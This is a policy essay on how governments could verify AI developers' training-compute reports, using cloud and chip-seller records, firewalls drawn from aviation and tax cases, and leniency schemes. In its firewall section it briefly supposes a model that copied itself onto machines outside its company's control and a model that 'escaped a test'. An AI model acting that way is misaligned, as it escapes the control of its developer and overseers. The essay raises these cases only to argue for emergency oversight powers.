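| Reporter | What it knows | What an honest report can cost it | What can check its figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The purpose of each run and everything that went into the model | A restriction on the model | Cloud bills, hardware logs, budgets |
| Cloud company | The customer, the number and type of chips, the hours, and roughly how hard the chips worked | The customer's business, and part of the value of any stake in the customer | The customer's payments, chip purchases, electricity use |
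| Chip seller | The buyer, the number and type of chips, and the delivery address | Future sales | Customs records and the buyer's declared chip holding |

Only the developer can say which operations belong to which model. A cloud company can see that a customer is running a large amount of work and can often guess what kind. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that billing information and basic technical data are probably enough to recognise large-scale training and measure its compute. Those records don't show what data a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. To learn that, a cloud company would need the customer's code and data, or new techniques that let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest.

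Many cloud companies have also promised not to look at their customers' data. *Compute Monitoring*, a law-journal article, describes how encryption and contract terms limit their access to it. The article also describes a constitutional problem in the United States, where a court may treat a company as an agent of the government if it has no purpose of its own for monitoring that data. Billing records should be easier to defend, since a cloud company would keep them anyway.

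A cloud bill is an incomplete record of compute use. A customer who reserves a cluster usually pays for it whether or not the chips are busy, so the bill measures capacity better than work done. If the customer is a reseller, the cloud company may not know who is using the machines.

A chip seller knows even less about how its chips are used, but its records set an upper limit on how much computing a buyer could have done with them. The 10,000 chips in the first example needed about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations, so a developer with access to no other chips can't have reached that total in 100 days. Officials can therefore rule out many companies without asking about their models.

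Sellers will report readily if reporting makes it easier to sell, as it does for exporters that can file reports instead of applying for an American licence. A seller has much less reason to report that it suspects a buyer of passing chips on, because it could lose a profitable customer.

### When the cloud company has its own reasons for silence

A cloud company normally loses much less from a restriction than the developer does. Suppose a developer rents 25,000 chips for 100 days at $2 an hour each. The cloud company takes in $120 million and earns $36 million at a 30% profit margin. As in the earlier example, officials restrict one in five of the runs they know about and discover three in ten hidden ones. If a restriction wipes out the whole $36 million, and filing and hiding the run are themselves free, a fine of about $17 million would make the cloud company report. On the same assumptions,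 a developer with $400 million at stake would need a fine of about $187 million. The earlier figure of $157 million was lower because it included the costs of filing and concealment.

The result depends heavily on the relationship between the two companies. Each of the other rows in this table changes one feature of the example.

| The cloud company's position | Smallest sufficient fine |
|---|---|
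| It has $36 million of profit at risk | $17 million |
| It also owns a quarter of the developer, which would lose $400 million | $63 million |
| The customer is sure to leave if the cloud company reports | $113 million |
| It has $1 billion of profit at risk, from a contract lasting many years | $467 million |

All these positions are realistic. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them, citing OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon and Google. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) puts cloud computing at $600 billion and describes Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet as dominating it. An appendix covers the conflicts of interest that arise when such companies operate at several levels of the AI industry.

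The problem in the third row is the easiest to fix. A customer can only leave for a more discreet cloud company if one exists, so the duty to report should apply to every cloud company above a certain size. If these companies automatically report every large customer, a report also no longer looks like an accusation. Investment and long contracts are harder to deal with. A legislator could set larger fines for cloud companies that own part of a customer, or require an outside auditor to confirm their figures.

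Some developers have no separate cloud company to report on them. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Meta builds computing capacity mainly for itself. A second report from the same company would add little. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to cover internal use, so that a company can't escape them by declining to call itself a customer, but this wouldn't provide a report from an independent party.

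Independent evidence then has to come from companies less directly involved in the computing. Chip sellers know what they delivered, and an electricity supplier knows how much power a site used. The electricity supplier wants to charge for every kilowatt-hour, and the amount it bills doesn't depend on whether officials see the bill. Electricity use is an imprecise measure because the same chips also draw power when serving customers, but it can show that a supposedly quiet site was busy for months. An auditor with access to the hardware logs could find out what the chips were doing during that time.

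Many employees would still know about a large internal run, so the threat described by the tax model remains, but it is weaker if only a small team can see how the company divides its computing between projects. Payroll staff, the bank and the employee all see a wage record, while few people outside a developer have any reason to look at its training logs.

### The cloud proposals and what became of them

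The idea of using cloud companies as intermediaries predates current AI laws. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create "know your customer" requirements for American cloud companies, according to Tech Policy Press. Banks have similar duties to check who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended such a scheme specifically for the computing behind advanced AI, and President Biden's executive order adopted part of the idea the same month the paper was published.

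In early 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign users and report certain kinds of AI training (Stankey, 2024, *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*). The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected a final rule before the end of the year.

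Heim and colleagues went further, proposing that cloud companies protect AI systems against theft, keep records of large users, verify what those users told the government, and in some cases cut off customers who broke the rules. They also wanted the records to cover American customers, because a scheme limited to foreigners would miss domestic risks.

Little of this has become law. The revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 removed the basis for the reports on AI training, though the 2021 order on customer identification was separate. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* still treats customer identification as a proposal and calls the lack of oversight a "glaring gap". It gives the example of Shenzhen University, which used advanced Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon's cloud. Reuters journalists discovered this by reading the university's own procurement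 documents, which revealed more than any report from the cloud provider. The case doesn't show that Amazon hid anything, since it had no general duty to report such customers.

The American chip rule of November 2026 has since introduced part of the record-keeping role through its customer checks. But the checks target companies linked to embargoed countries, so officials can't learn from them how much compute an American developer has used to train a model.

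### Dividing the work

The developer should report the total compute for each model, explain what it counted and keep the logs. Only the developer can do this. A cloud company that had to decide whether a customer had crossed the reporting threshold would often get it wrong, so it should instead report facts it already records: the customer and its ultimate parent, the type and number of chips, the dates, and the chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran). Chip sellers should report deliveries, which officials can also use to reconcile national chip totals.

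Cloud companies should have to report at a lower compute threshold than developers. Otherwise, a developer that rents from several clouds could cross its own threshold without appearing in any of their reports. The lower threshold covers more customers, but the extra cost is small if the report comes straight from the billing system. The lower threshold also helps officials notice developers that should have filed and didn't.

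The gap between 6% and 1% in the American tax figures suggests another step. Withholding makes evasion harder because the employer sends in the tax before the worker receives the money. Similarly, a cloud company could ask for a receipt before it starts a very large reservation, showing that the developer has either filed a report or declared that the planned run is below the reporting threshold. The cloud company would only check that the receipt exists, which is much easier than judging whether a model is safe. A developer hiding a reportable run would then have to make a false statement instead of simply not filing. Wages differ from other income in many ways, so the tax figures can't show how much a receipt would help.

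Officials should expect developers to adjust the figures that nobody else can verify. In *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority confronted them with evidence of undeclared sales. The firms declared more sales, but they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of sales. A developer that can't dispute its chip-hours could likewise claim that the chips ran slowly or were doing something else.

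Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 8.2 × 10^25 operations, below a threshold of 10^26. Its cloud provider reports that the developer used 33,000 chips for 120 days, or about 95 million chip-hours. If each chip averaged 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, the total would be 1.37 × 10^26 operations. The cloud figure is 67% higher than the developer's, and the 30% error that the European guidelines allow is too small to explain the gap.

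The two companies measured different things, so neither has necessarily lied. Officials ask both for more detail, and the hardware logs show the time divided as follows.

| Use of the chips | Chip-hours | Average share of top speed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the new model | 60 million | 38% | 8.2 × 10^25 |
| Generating text | 30 million | 18% | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Idle or under repair | 5 million | None | None |

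The first row matches the developer's report, so the dispute is now about the second. The developer says that an older model was answering customers' questions, which doesn't count as training. But reinforcement learning also consists largely of a model generating answers, which a scoring system then rates, and the two can look much the same to the cloud company. If the text was generated to train the new model, the total is just over 10^26 and the developer should have reported a model above the threshold.

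The developer's other records can show whether it used the chips to serve customers or to run reinforcement learning, which the cloud company can't determine. Thirty million chip-hours at $2 each cost $60 million, so a service that size should have customer requests and sales to match. Reinforcement learning should instead produce saved versions of the model and scores for its answers. If an inspector asks for both sets of records, an honest developer can easily clear itself.

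The chip seller's report may still change the answer. Suppose the seller reports delivering 5,000 similar chips to the developer's own building before the run began. Over the same 120 days, at 40% of top speed, those chips could have added 2.1 × 10^25 operations that don't appear on any cloud bill. That would put the model over the threshold even if all the disputed chip-hours had gone to customers, so officials also have to ask what the chips were used for.

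## Keeping reported data apart from enforcement

Answering questions like these gives officials a detailed picture of a developer's business, and one honest answer may lead them to restrict a model. A regulator can reduce developers' fear of answering by setting up a *firewall*, a legal or organisational barrier that stops officials from using reported data for enforcement.

### Barriers from weak to strong

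| Barrier | What it protects a developer from | What the regulator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy from the public | Rivals, journalists and private lawsuits | Outside scrutiny of the filings |
| Limits on use | Agencies with other aims, such as tax or immigration | Some of the help those agencies could give |
| Ban on use as the sole evidence | A restriction or fine based only on its own filing | Quick decisions, because officials must find other proof |
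| Separate agency that holds the data | Enforcement staff who search the filings for leads | Most of those leads |
| Release of totals only | Any decision aimed at it alone | All use of the filings in individual cases |

Keeping filings secret from the public makes reporting less risky for a developer, since rivals can't read its compute figures. But the officials who can restrict the model still see everything. Limiting how the data can be used also leaves the regulator's powers intact, because it only bars purposes that the law doesn't list.

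A ban on using reported data as the sole evidence constrains the regulator, but less than it seems to. An inspector who reads about an unusual cluster in a filing can visit the site and then rely on what the visit turns up. American prosecutors face the same problem when a witness is compelled to testify in exchange for a promise not to use the testimony. Since *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), prosecutors who later charge that witness have had to prove that their evidence came from an independent source. A compute law could likewise require the regulator to prove that its evidence came from a source independent of the filing.

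If a separate agency collects the filings, enforcement staff never see them and can't be tempted to use them. Releasing only totals protects the data more, but it works badly when few companies contribute. If two developers report a combined 9 × 10^26 operations, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's.

In the earlier formula, a firewall multiplies the term for fear of restriction, (1 − p)qL, by *k*, the developer's estimate of the chance that the firewall fails. In the first example, that term was $56 million, and filing cost less than silence only if the fine was at least about $157 million. If the developer expects the firewall to fail half the time, a fine of $63 million is enough. If it puts the chance below about one in six, a fine of $1 million is enough.

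### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

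The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, announced a confidential reporting programme in spring 1975 and promised not to punish those who used it. After six months the programme had received no reports, according to the pilots' association AOPA.

Pilots had reasons to doubt the promise. The FAA wrote the rules and punished people who broke them. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA study of near-collisions whose participants came to believe that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. Another FAA scheme, for reporting near misses, began in 1968 with a promise of immunity. The FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme. The airline pilots' union now told the FAA that the agency "cannot be the recipient" of the information.

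The union proposed NASA, which had no power to discipline pilots and was already studying human error in flight. According to NASA, the two agencies agreed in August 1975 that the FAA would pay for the programme and grant the immunity, while NASA would run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

In the system's early years, NASA staff first screened each report for crimes and accidents. If they found either, they sent the report, with the reporter's name attached, to the Justice Department or to the board that investigates accidents, and copied the FAA. For all other reports, an analyst removed anything that could identify the people involved, ideally within 72 hours, and NASA destroyed the original after 45 days. The reporter got back a strip from the form as proof of filing.

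Pilots received two kinds of protection. The FAA could not use a report to discipline anyone unless the report concerned a crime or an accident. It also agreed to waive punishment if somebody had filed a report in time and the FAA learned of the violation another way, such as from a controller. The waiver did not cover crimes, accidents, reckless flying, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

At first, one report was enough for the waiver to protect everyone involved in an incident. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but could not take another 116 because of the waiver. The agency's head, Langhorne Bond, complained that at least one airline had handed out blank forms and told its pilots to file whenever they came close to a violation. In March 1979 Bond proposed to end the waiver but keep the reports anonymous.

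Pilots and controllers protested, and the chairman of the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA disputed Bond's figures. About 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed. Under the compromise that followed, the waiver covered only people who had filed a report themselves, could prove they had done so within ten days, and had no earlier violation. The FAA could still record the violation, but it would not impose a fine or suspend a licence. Under the waiver's current terms, the violation must also have been unintentional, and only earlier violations from the past five years count.

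### What the number of reports can prove

The system soon received more than 5,000 reports a year, although its designers had expected 2,000. By 1997 it was receiving about 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million in total.

These figures measure how many reports were filed, not how many incidents occurred or how honest the reporters were. Air traffic has grown, and since 1979 each person involved in an incident has had to file a separate report to be safe from punishment. Pilots who fear discipline also have a reason to file, so the volume partly reflects demand for immunity. That demand probably had little effect in the early years, when only about 3% of reports concerned matters on which the FAA might have taken enforcement action. NASA calls the number of accidents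 that the system has prevented "unknowable".

The comparison with the FAA's own programme is more informative, because both versions promised not to punish reporters but only the one NASA ran succeeded. Accounts differ on how much reporting increased. Eisenbraun cites testimony that volume rose about tenfold, which implies that the FAA had received at least a few reports. Pilots' and controllers' organisations also began urging their members to take part, so NASA's involvement wasn't the only change. The comparison is still good evidence that the same promise can draw more reports when someone other than the enforcer holds the data. Reports kept rising after 1979, so protecting everyone involved in an incident seems not to have been essential.

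Compute reports would be harder to anonymize than aviation safety reports. NASA can remove a pilot's name from an account of a misheard clearance without losing the safety lesson. But a report of a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 60,000 chips would practically identify the developer, because so few companies could have carried it out.

### When tax data reached immigration officers

American tax law makes it a crime for officials to wilfully disclose tax information without authority. For years that protection helped persuade immigrants without legal status to pay income tax, using a special number for people who can't get a Social Security number. In 2006, IRS officials warned that sharing data with immigration authorities might push some of these workers into underground jobs, as the State of Minnesota (2026) and other states pointed out in a court brief.

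In April 2025 the Treasury agreed that the IRS would give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under an existing exception for criminal investigations. A request under that exception must include the person's name and address, and only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information.

The barrier then broke down within the IRS itself. The acting commissioner resigned over the agreement (Hussein 2026, *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*). The chief counsel refused a demand for more than 7 million addresses because it did not comply with the law, and lost the post two days later (Asher-Schapiro 2025, *The IRS Is Building a Vast System*). Meanwhile, engineers at the agency were finishing a system to answer such requests automatically.

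ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people that summer, and the IRS supplied 47,289, all to a single ICE employee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). For most matches, the IRS had checked only that ICE's address field contained a number that could be a zip code, and some of the entries read "Unknown Address".

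The courts treated the agreement differently from how the IRS carried it out. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington found the agreement probably lawful as written, because the statute gives addresses less protection than other details on a return. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had already blocked the IRS's actual procedure in November 2025, in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). The appeals court upheld that order on 8 September 2026, holding that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. Another judge, in Massachusetts, barred ICE in February from using the addresses it already had, and the government appealed.

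The courts restored the separation between tax data and immigration enforcement after ICE had already received tens of thousands of addresses. ICE has said it did not use the data to deport people, according to Brookings, but taxpayers have no way to check.

Nobody has yet published a reliable national measure of the effect on filing. Axios' *Mass. tax preparers brace for "chilling effect" among immigrants* (2026) reports that at one Massachusetts nonprofit, returns from people with the special numbers fell by 25% in 2025, to just over 100. Applications for new numbers fell to 35, a quarter of the previous year's total. The nonprofit is among the groups suing the government, and its waiting list began to shrink when President Trump took office, before the agreement existed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Worried about exposure to ICE, more immigrants hold off filing taxes* (2026) reports that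 a Maryland tax firm lost more than 550 regular clients, about 15% of its customers. Some had stopped filing out of fear, but the authorities had deported others, and many families had lost a tax credit that made filing worthwhile.

The Yale Budget Lab projects that the government will lose between $147 billion and $479 billion in tax revenue over ten years. That estimate includes the effects of deportations and lower immigration as well as of people who stop filing. The local figures also show a fall, but they can't show how much of it came from the data sharing.

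The reason the legal protection failed is clearer. The statute had narrow terms and severe penalties, but the agency that held the data also decided whether each request met those terms, and its leaders answered to an administration that wanted the data. A compute law with a general exception for criminal investigations could fail in the same way. The government can also expand what it collects. Associated Press' *A new Trump proposal would require tax filers to disclose citizenship status* (2026) describes a plan to add a citizenship question to the main tax form.

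### The survey that bitcoin miners stopped

In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the US Department of Energy, ordered 82 bitcoin mining companies to report their electricity use. It used an emergency procedure to start collecting data within weeks. The EIA estimated that mining consumed 0.6% to 2.3% of the country's electricity.

The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued on 22 February and won a temporary halt to the EIA's survey. They settled on 1 March, according to Baker McKenzie (2024). The EIA agreed to stop the survey and destroy the data it had received. It must also invite public comment before any new survey, according to Blockworks' *EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle*.

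The miners feared for their trade secrets and distrusted the government's motives. The headline of *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024) included the quotation "We don't want politics infecting data." A lawyer at Gray Reed, which represented the miners, said the government had singled out one industry "for political reasons".

No court ruled on whether those fears were justified. Much of the legal argument concerned the rushed procedure, so a slower survey with the same questions might have survived. Still, the miners feared the survey even though it came from an agency that publishes statistics and has no power to close a mine. They seem to have worried about what other parts of the government would do with the figures.

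### What present reporting laws promise

The most developed American limit on how governments may use reported data is in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Under the act, companies in sectors such as energy and banking are to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. Governments may not regulate or punish a company based on information they obtained solely through its report, unless a regulator accepts that report in place of one of its own. The public can't obtain the reports through freedom of information requests, and nobody can use them as evidence in court.

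A company that fails to report loses much of this protection. The agency can subpoena the information, and if the answers suggest a violation, it may pass them to a regulator or to prosecutors. The firewall therefore makes reporting safer and gives companies a reason to file on time.

The AI laws offer much less protection. California's SB 53 keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments out of public records. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The Office of Emergency Services must consider trade secrets and security before it forwards an incident report to another authority, but the Act does not stop that authority from using the report in a penalty case. New York's law even encourages referrals to the attorney general. The EU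 AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information, but the Commission also imposes the fines.

These choices fit the purpose of the laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which set out principles behind SB 53, suggested that existing regulators could act on the risks that incident reports reveal. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy. That aim is reasonable, but it creates a ratchet effect for developers, because what a developer reports now may shape the rules for its next model. Even a perfect firewall around individual filings would not remove that worry, because legislators can tighten the rules based on aggregate data.

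### Does a firewall defeat the purpose of the report?

Many people want compute reports so that officials can stop a dangerous model. To them, a firewall protects the most reckless developer as much as the most careful one, and it leaves officials with warnings they are not allowed to act on. Aviation is a poor precedent because the FAA lost some deterrence when it gave up punishing pilots for past mistakes, while an AI regulator would lose the chance to prevent harm. If that harm occurred and the public learned that a government office had known about the model for months, legislators would probably repeal the law.

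How much the regulator loses with a firewall depends on what developers would do without one. Suppose developers carry out 100 large runs, and officials would restrict 20 of them if they knew about all 100. Without a firewall, officials restrict all 20 if every developer reports. If fear keeps every developer silent, inspectors find 30 of the runs and officials restrict about six. With a perfect firewall, officials also restrict about six, because they can act only on what the inspectors find. So the firewall prevents up to 14 restrictions if developers would have reported anyway, and none if they would all have stayed silent. In the second case, the firewall also lets the regulator learn that 100 runs took place.

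Developers sometimes report incidents even when no firewall separates reporting from enforcement. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI did so even though the Commission can fine it. But it also disclosed the incident publicly, so not telling the regulator would have gained it very little. A developer can much more easily keep a training run secret if nothing about the run attracts public attention.

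The usual reply to the objection is that the government can ask for two filings. A statistical filing would cover training compute, chip holdings and efficiency, and would be kept strictly separate from enforcement. Officials would use the totals to set thresholds and plan inspections. A case filing, containing the notification and safety tests for a particular model, would go to the regulator and could lead to a restriction. If the statistical office counts 100 large runs and the regulator's register lists 40, officials know that 60 are missing from the register.

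The firewall does less to get accurate figures from developers with something to hide than from those that comply or are unsure whether a run counts. A developer that sends the statistical office a figure above the reporting line and sends the regulator nothing has created a record of its own offence. A developer that plans to deceive the regulator will therefore be tempted to deceive the statistical office too, unless it trusts the firewall almost completely.

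Keeping reported data apart from enforcement also fails when a filing reveals an imminent danger. Suppose a developer explains an odd jump in its compute by saying that a model had started copies of itself on machines outside the company's control. A sensible government would act on that filing rather than just include it in an annual total. NASA has responded to reported hazards by sending out more than 8,150 alerts that omit the reporter's name. That works for a badly marked runway, but an alert about one dangerous model is useless unless it identifies the model.

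The law therefore needs an emergency exception, even though the exception raises *k*. If a narrow exception adds five percentage points to the chance that the enforcement office sees a filing, the expected cost of filing in the first example rises by $2.8 million, and the developer still files. A vague exception could undo the firewall. If developers expect the firewall to fail 30% of the time, the expected cost rises by almost $17 million, and the regulator then needs a fine of about $26 million.

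### A design for compute data

A statistical agency with its own lawyers and computers should hold the data, and it should have no role in licensing, inspecting or fining developers. The US proposal of 2024 would instead have sent compute reports to the bureau that administers export licences. The EIA's experience suggests that being called a statistical agency is not enough, so the law should also protect staff who refuse an improper request and make it a crime to disclose a filing without authority.

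Developers would report the total compute for each model, including models somewhat below the threshold. They would also report their chip holdings and explain what they counted. They would leave out code, model weights and test results, which the statisticians don't need. The regulator would still receive notifications and incident reports directly.

| What the enforcement office wants | What happens |
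|---|---|
| The number of models that passed 10^26 operations last year | The agency publishes it, if enough developers contributed |
| A list of developers above the line that never notified the regulator | The agency refuses, because the request names nobody |
| One developer's figures, after an employee says that its model escaped a test | A judge decides |
| Nothing yet, but the agency's own staff see an imminent danger | The agency warns one named official that day and tells the judge afterwards |

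The refusal in the second row is the design's real drawback, because the list would be very useful to the regulator and the agency could produce it in minutes. The agency can offer a count instead. If four developers passed the line and only two notified the regulator, inspectors would know that two were missing. But only five or six companies can afford such a run, so an exact count comes close to naming them. The agency may have to report a range, such as "three to six", or combine several years.

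Before releasing one developer's figures, the judge would have to find that evidence from outside the filings points to a serious danger from a particular model, that the figures would help officials deal with it, and that officials could not get the figures elsewhere in time. The order would name the investigator who receives the data and limit its use to that case. The developer would hear of the order within 30 days, unless the judge postponed the notice. Under these terms, a request like ICE's for 1.28 million addresses would have failed at the start, whether or not the agency's top lawyer kept the job.

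The agency should also delete what it no longer needs. NASA's rule of destroying originals after 45 days is the surest protection in any of these cases, because nobody can obtain the records afterward. The agency would have to keep compute figures longer, perhaps for three years, to give auditors time to compare them with cloud bills and chip deliveries.

Outside auditors would look for leaks. A log that the enforcement office can't edit should record every request for a filing and every view of one, and each enforcement case should record where its first lead came from and when. Auditors can then compare the two. Suppose inspectors visit ten developers in a year, and eight are in the quarter of the industry with the largest confidential figures. If the visits had nothing to do with size, a count that high would occur about once in 2,400 years. But the inspectors may have followed public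 news of large data centres, so the auditors would need to read the recorded leads before accusing anyone.

Developers' behaviour can give an earlier warning. If their reported training accounted for 70% of the chip-hours on their cloud bills one year and 45% the next, they may have stopped trusting the agency. Or they may have gained many customers and used more of the chips to serve them. The auditors could check the developers' sales before deciding which explanation fits.

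## Leniency for late reporters and rewards for informants

A firewall may reassure a developer that is about to file, but it does little for one that should have filed last year. Coming forward would give officials the evidence to fine that developer, so it may stay silent and hide its next run too. Legislators can offer such a developer a *safe harbour*, a promise of reduced or no penalty for those who meet stated conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends safe harbours, but for outside researchers and auditors who test AI systems in good faith.

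### What the promise has to specify

A company that can't tell whether its mistake qualifies for leniency is unlikely to risk asking, so the law has to specify which conduct qualifies and which violations are too serious. It also has to set a deadline and specify what the company must put right. Four American programmes handle these points differently.

| Programme | Deadline | What the reporter must do | Who or what is excluded | What the reporter escapes |
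|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Before officials have the information and open an inquiry | Give a full account within 180 days | No fixed list; officials weigh aggravating factors | Part of the fine, at officials' discretion |
| Environmental audit policy | 21 days after discovery, and before officials find the violation | Correct it, normally within 60 days | Repeat violations and serious harm | 75% or 100% of the punitive part of the fine |
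| Offshore tax disclosure (2009 to 2018) | Before the tax authority learns of the account | Amend several years of returns; pay the tax, interest and a penalty | Money from illegal sources | Criminal prosecution and some larger fines |
| Cartel leniency | Before any other member of the cartel | Stop, cooperate and compensate victims | Ringleaders and firms that coerced others | Criminal charges and fines |

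The law must also specify whether the promise covers only the penalty or also any restriction. All four programmes cover only the penalty. Under BIS's *Voluntary self-disclosure* rules, a company that reports an unlawful shipment generally needs permission before it can service or resell the goods. Permission doesn't excuse the original violation, and the company still needs any licence that the next shipment requires.

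### How much a waived fine is worth

Suppose a developer has hidden a training run. The fine is $100 million, and the developer thinks officials have a 30% chance of finding out. If the developer is concerned only about the fine, its expected cost of staying silent is $30 million. Officials can therefore charge a self-reporter about $30 million without weakening deterrence, as Kaplow and Shavell showed.

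The restriction from the earlier example adds a 20% chance of losing $400 million once officials know about the run, an expected loss of $80 million. If the developer stays silent, its expected cost is 30% of the $100 million fine plus 30% of that $80 million, or $54 million. If it comes forward, it faces the whole $80 million even if officials waive the entire fine, so it does better to stay silent.

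With *F* as the full fine, *p* as the chance of discovery and qL as the expected loss from restriction, the most a developer will pay to come forward is:

pF − (1 − p)qL

The table applies this to the $100 million fine, leaving out the small costs of filing and of continued concealment.

| Chance that officials restrict a known run | They find 30% of hidden runs | They find 60% | They find 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
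| None | $30 million | $60 million | $90 million |
| 2% | $24 million | $57 million | $89 million |
| 5% | $16 million | $52 million | $88 million |
| 20% | Even a full waiver fails | $28 million | $82 million |

When the chance of restriction is 20%, a full waiver of penalties persuades the developer to come forward only if it thinks the chance of being discovered is above about 44%. So leniency on penalties can work for developers who have little fear of restriction or who expect to be caught.

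If officials went further and promised never to restrict a model whose developer comes forward, a developer could protect a dangerous model by hiding it first and confessing later. A safer promise is to apply the same tests as for a filing made on time, without counting the lateness as a reason to restrict the model. Officials could also promise a quick decision and let the work continue meanwhile, unless they find an imminent danger. At $2 an hour per chip, a 30-day pause on a 25,000-chip cluster wastes $36 million, more than the self-reporter's fine.

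### Self-disclosure in American export control

Export control is the closest existing parallel to a rule on chip holdings because it concerns some of the same companies and the same chips. A company that finds a significant violation sends BIS a short notice and then has 180 days to submit a full account. BIS recommends checking the previous five years, since violations that the company doesn't disclose earn no credit. Senior management must authorise the disclosure, so an employee who emails BIS without that approval doesn't secure leniency for the company.

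BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) sets the starting point for fines in non-egregious cases at up to half the value of the transaction if the company disclosed the violation, and up to the full value if it didn't. On those figures, a company would expect disclosure to lower its fine only if it puts the chance of discovery above 50%.

The same rule made silence riskier. BIS now treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. Previously, a company that stayed silent only gave up its discount. For large transactions, the legal maximum is twice the transaction's value. If concealment raised the fine to that maximum, a company would expect to pay less by disclosing whenever the chance of discovery was above 25%. BIS has also tried to stop companies from avoiding the choice by never looking for violations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's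 *Feds again encourage self disclosure of export control and sanctions violations* quotes its warning against "self-blinding".

Two settlements from 2026 show how much penalties can differ. The German engineering company Bosch disclosed that it had sold about $72.4 million of sensors and software to Huawei without the required licence. In June, BIS (2026) announced a penalty of $36.2 million, half the value of the goods. According to the Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, prosecutors dropped the criminal case and Bosch agreed to give up $11.4 million in profits, part of which counts towards the fine. Four months earlier, BIS (2026) had fined the chip equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million, the legal maximum, for unlicensed shipments worth $126 million.

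Applied Materials thus paid four times as much as Bosch for each dollar of goods. Long (2026) reports in *Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* that neither Applied Materials nor the disk-drive maker Seagate, which paid $300 million in 2023, had disclosed its violation. He contrasts them with GlobalFoundries and Teledyne FLIR, which did disclose and paid $500,000 and $1 million. He notes that the four cases differed in severity, so the gap overstates the reward for disclosure. For example, Applied Materials had sent its equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary.

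BIS introduced a fast track in June 2022 that resolves most disclosures of minor violations within 60 days. When it updated its policy the following April, it had seen no material change in the number of disclosures, according to WTTL's *Axelrod clarifies self disclosure policy*. Ten months was a short trial, but easier disclosure may not matter much to a company that doesn't expect to be caught.

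Companies also watch what happens to those that come forward. The law firm Troutman notes that BIS fined the engineering company Exyte even though Exyte had disclosed its own violation, and suggests that companies may settle such problems internally if the government treats disclosers more harshly. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that fines are rising while official training and outreach have slowed. Higher fines raise the penalty for concealed violations, but also for disclosed ones if the discount for disclosure stays at half.

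### What brought polluters, tax evaders and cartels forward

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered leniency to companies that find, report and correct their own violations. If a company meets all nine of the EPA's conditions, the agency waives the part of the penalty based on the seriousness of the violation. If the company meets every condition except having found the violation through systematic checks, the agency reduces that part by 75%. In both cases, the company may still have to pay the amount it saved by not complying, such as the cost of a filter it should have installed.

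*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. One possible reason is that regulators tend to inspect facilities they already suspect, and those facilities may have more to disclose. The pattern also fits the idea that a recent inspection makes another seem more likely.

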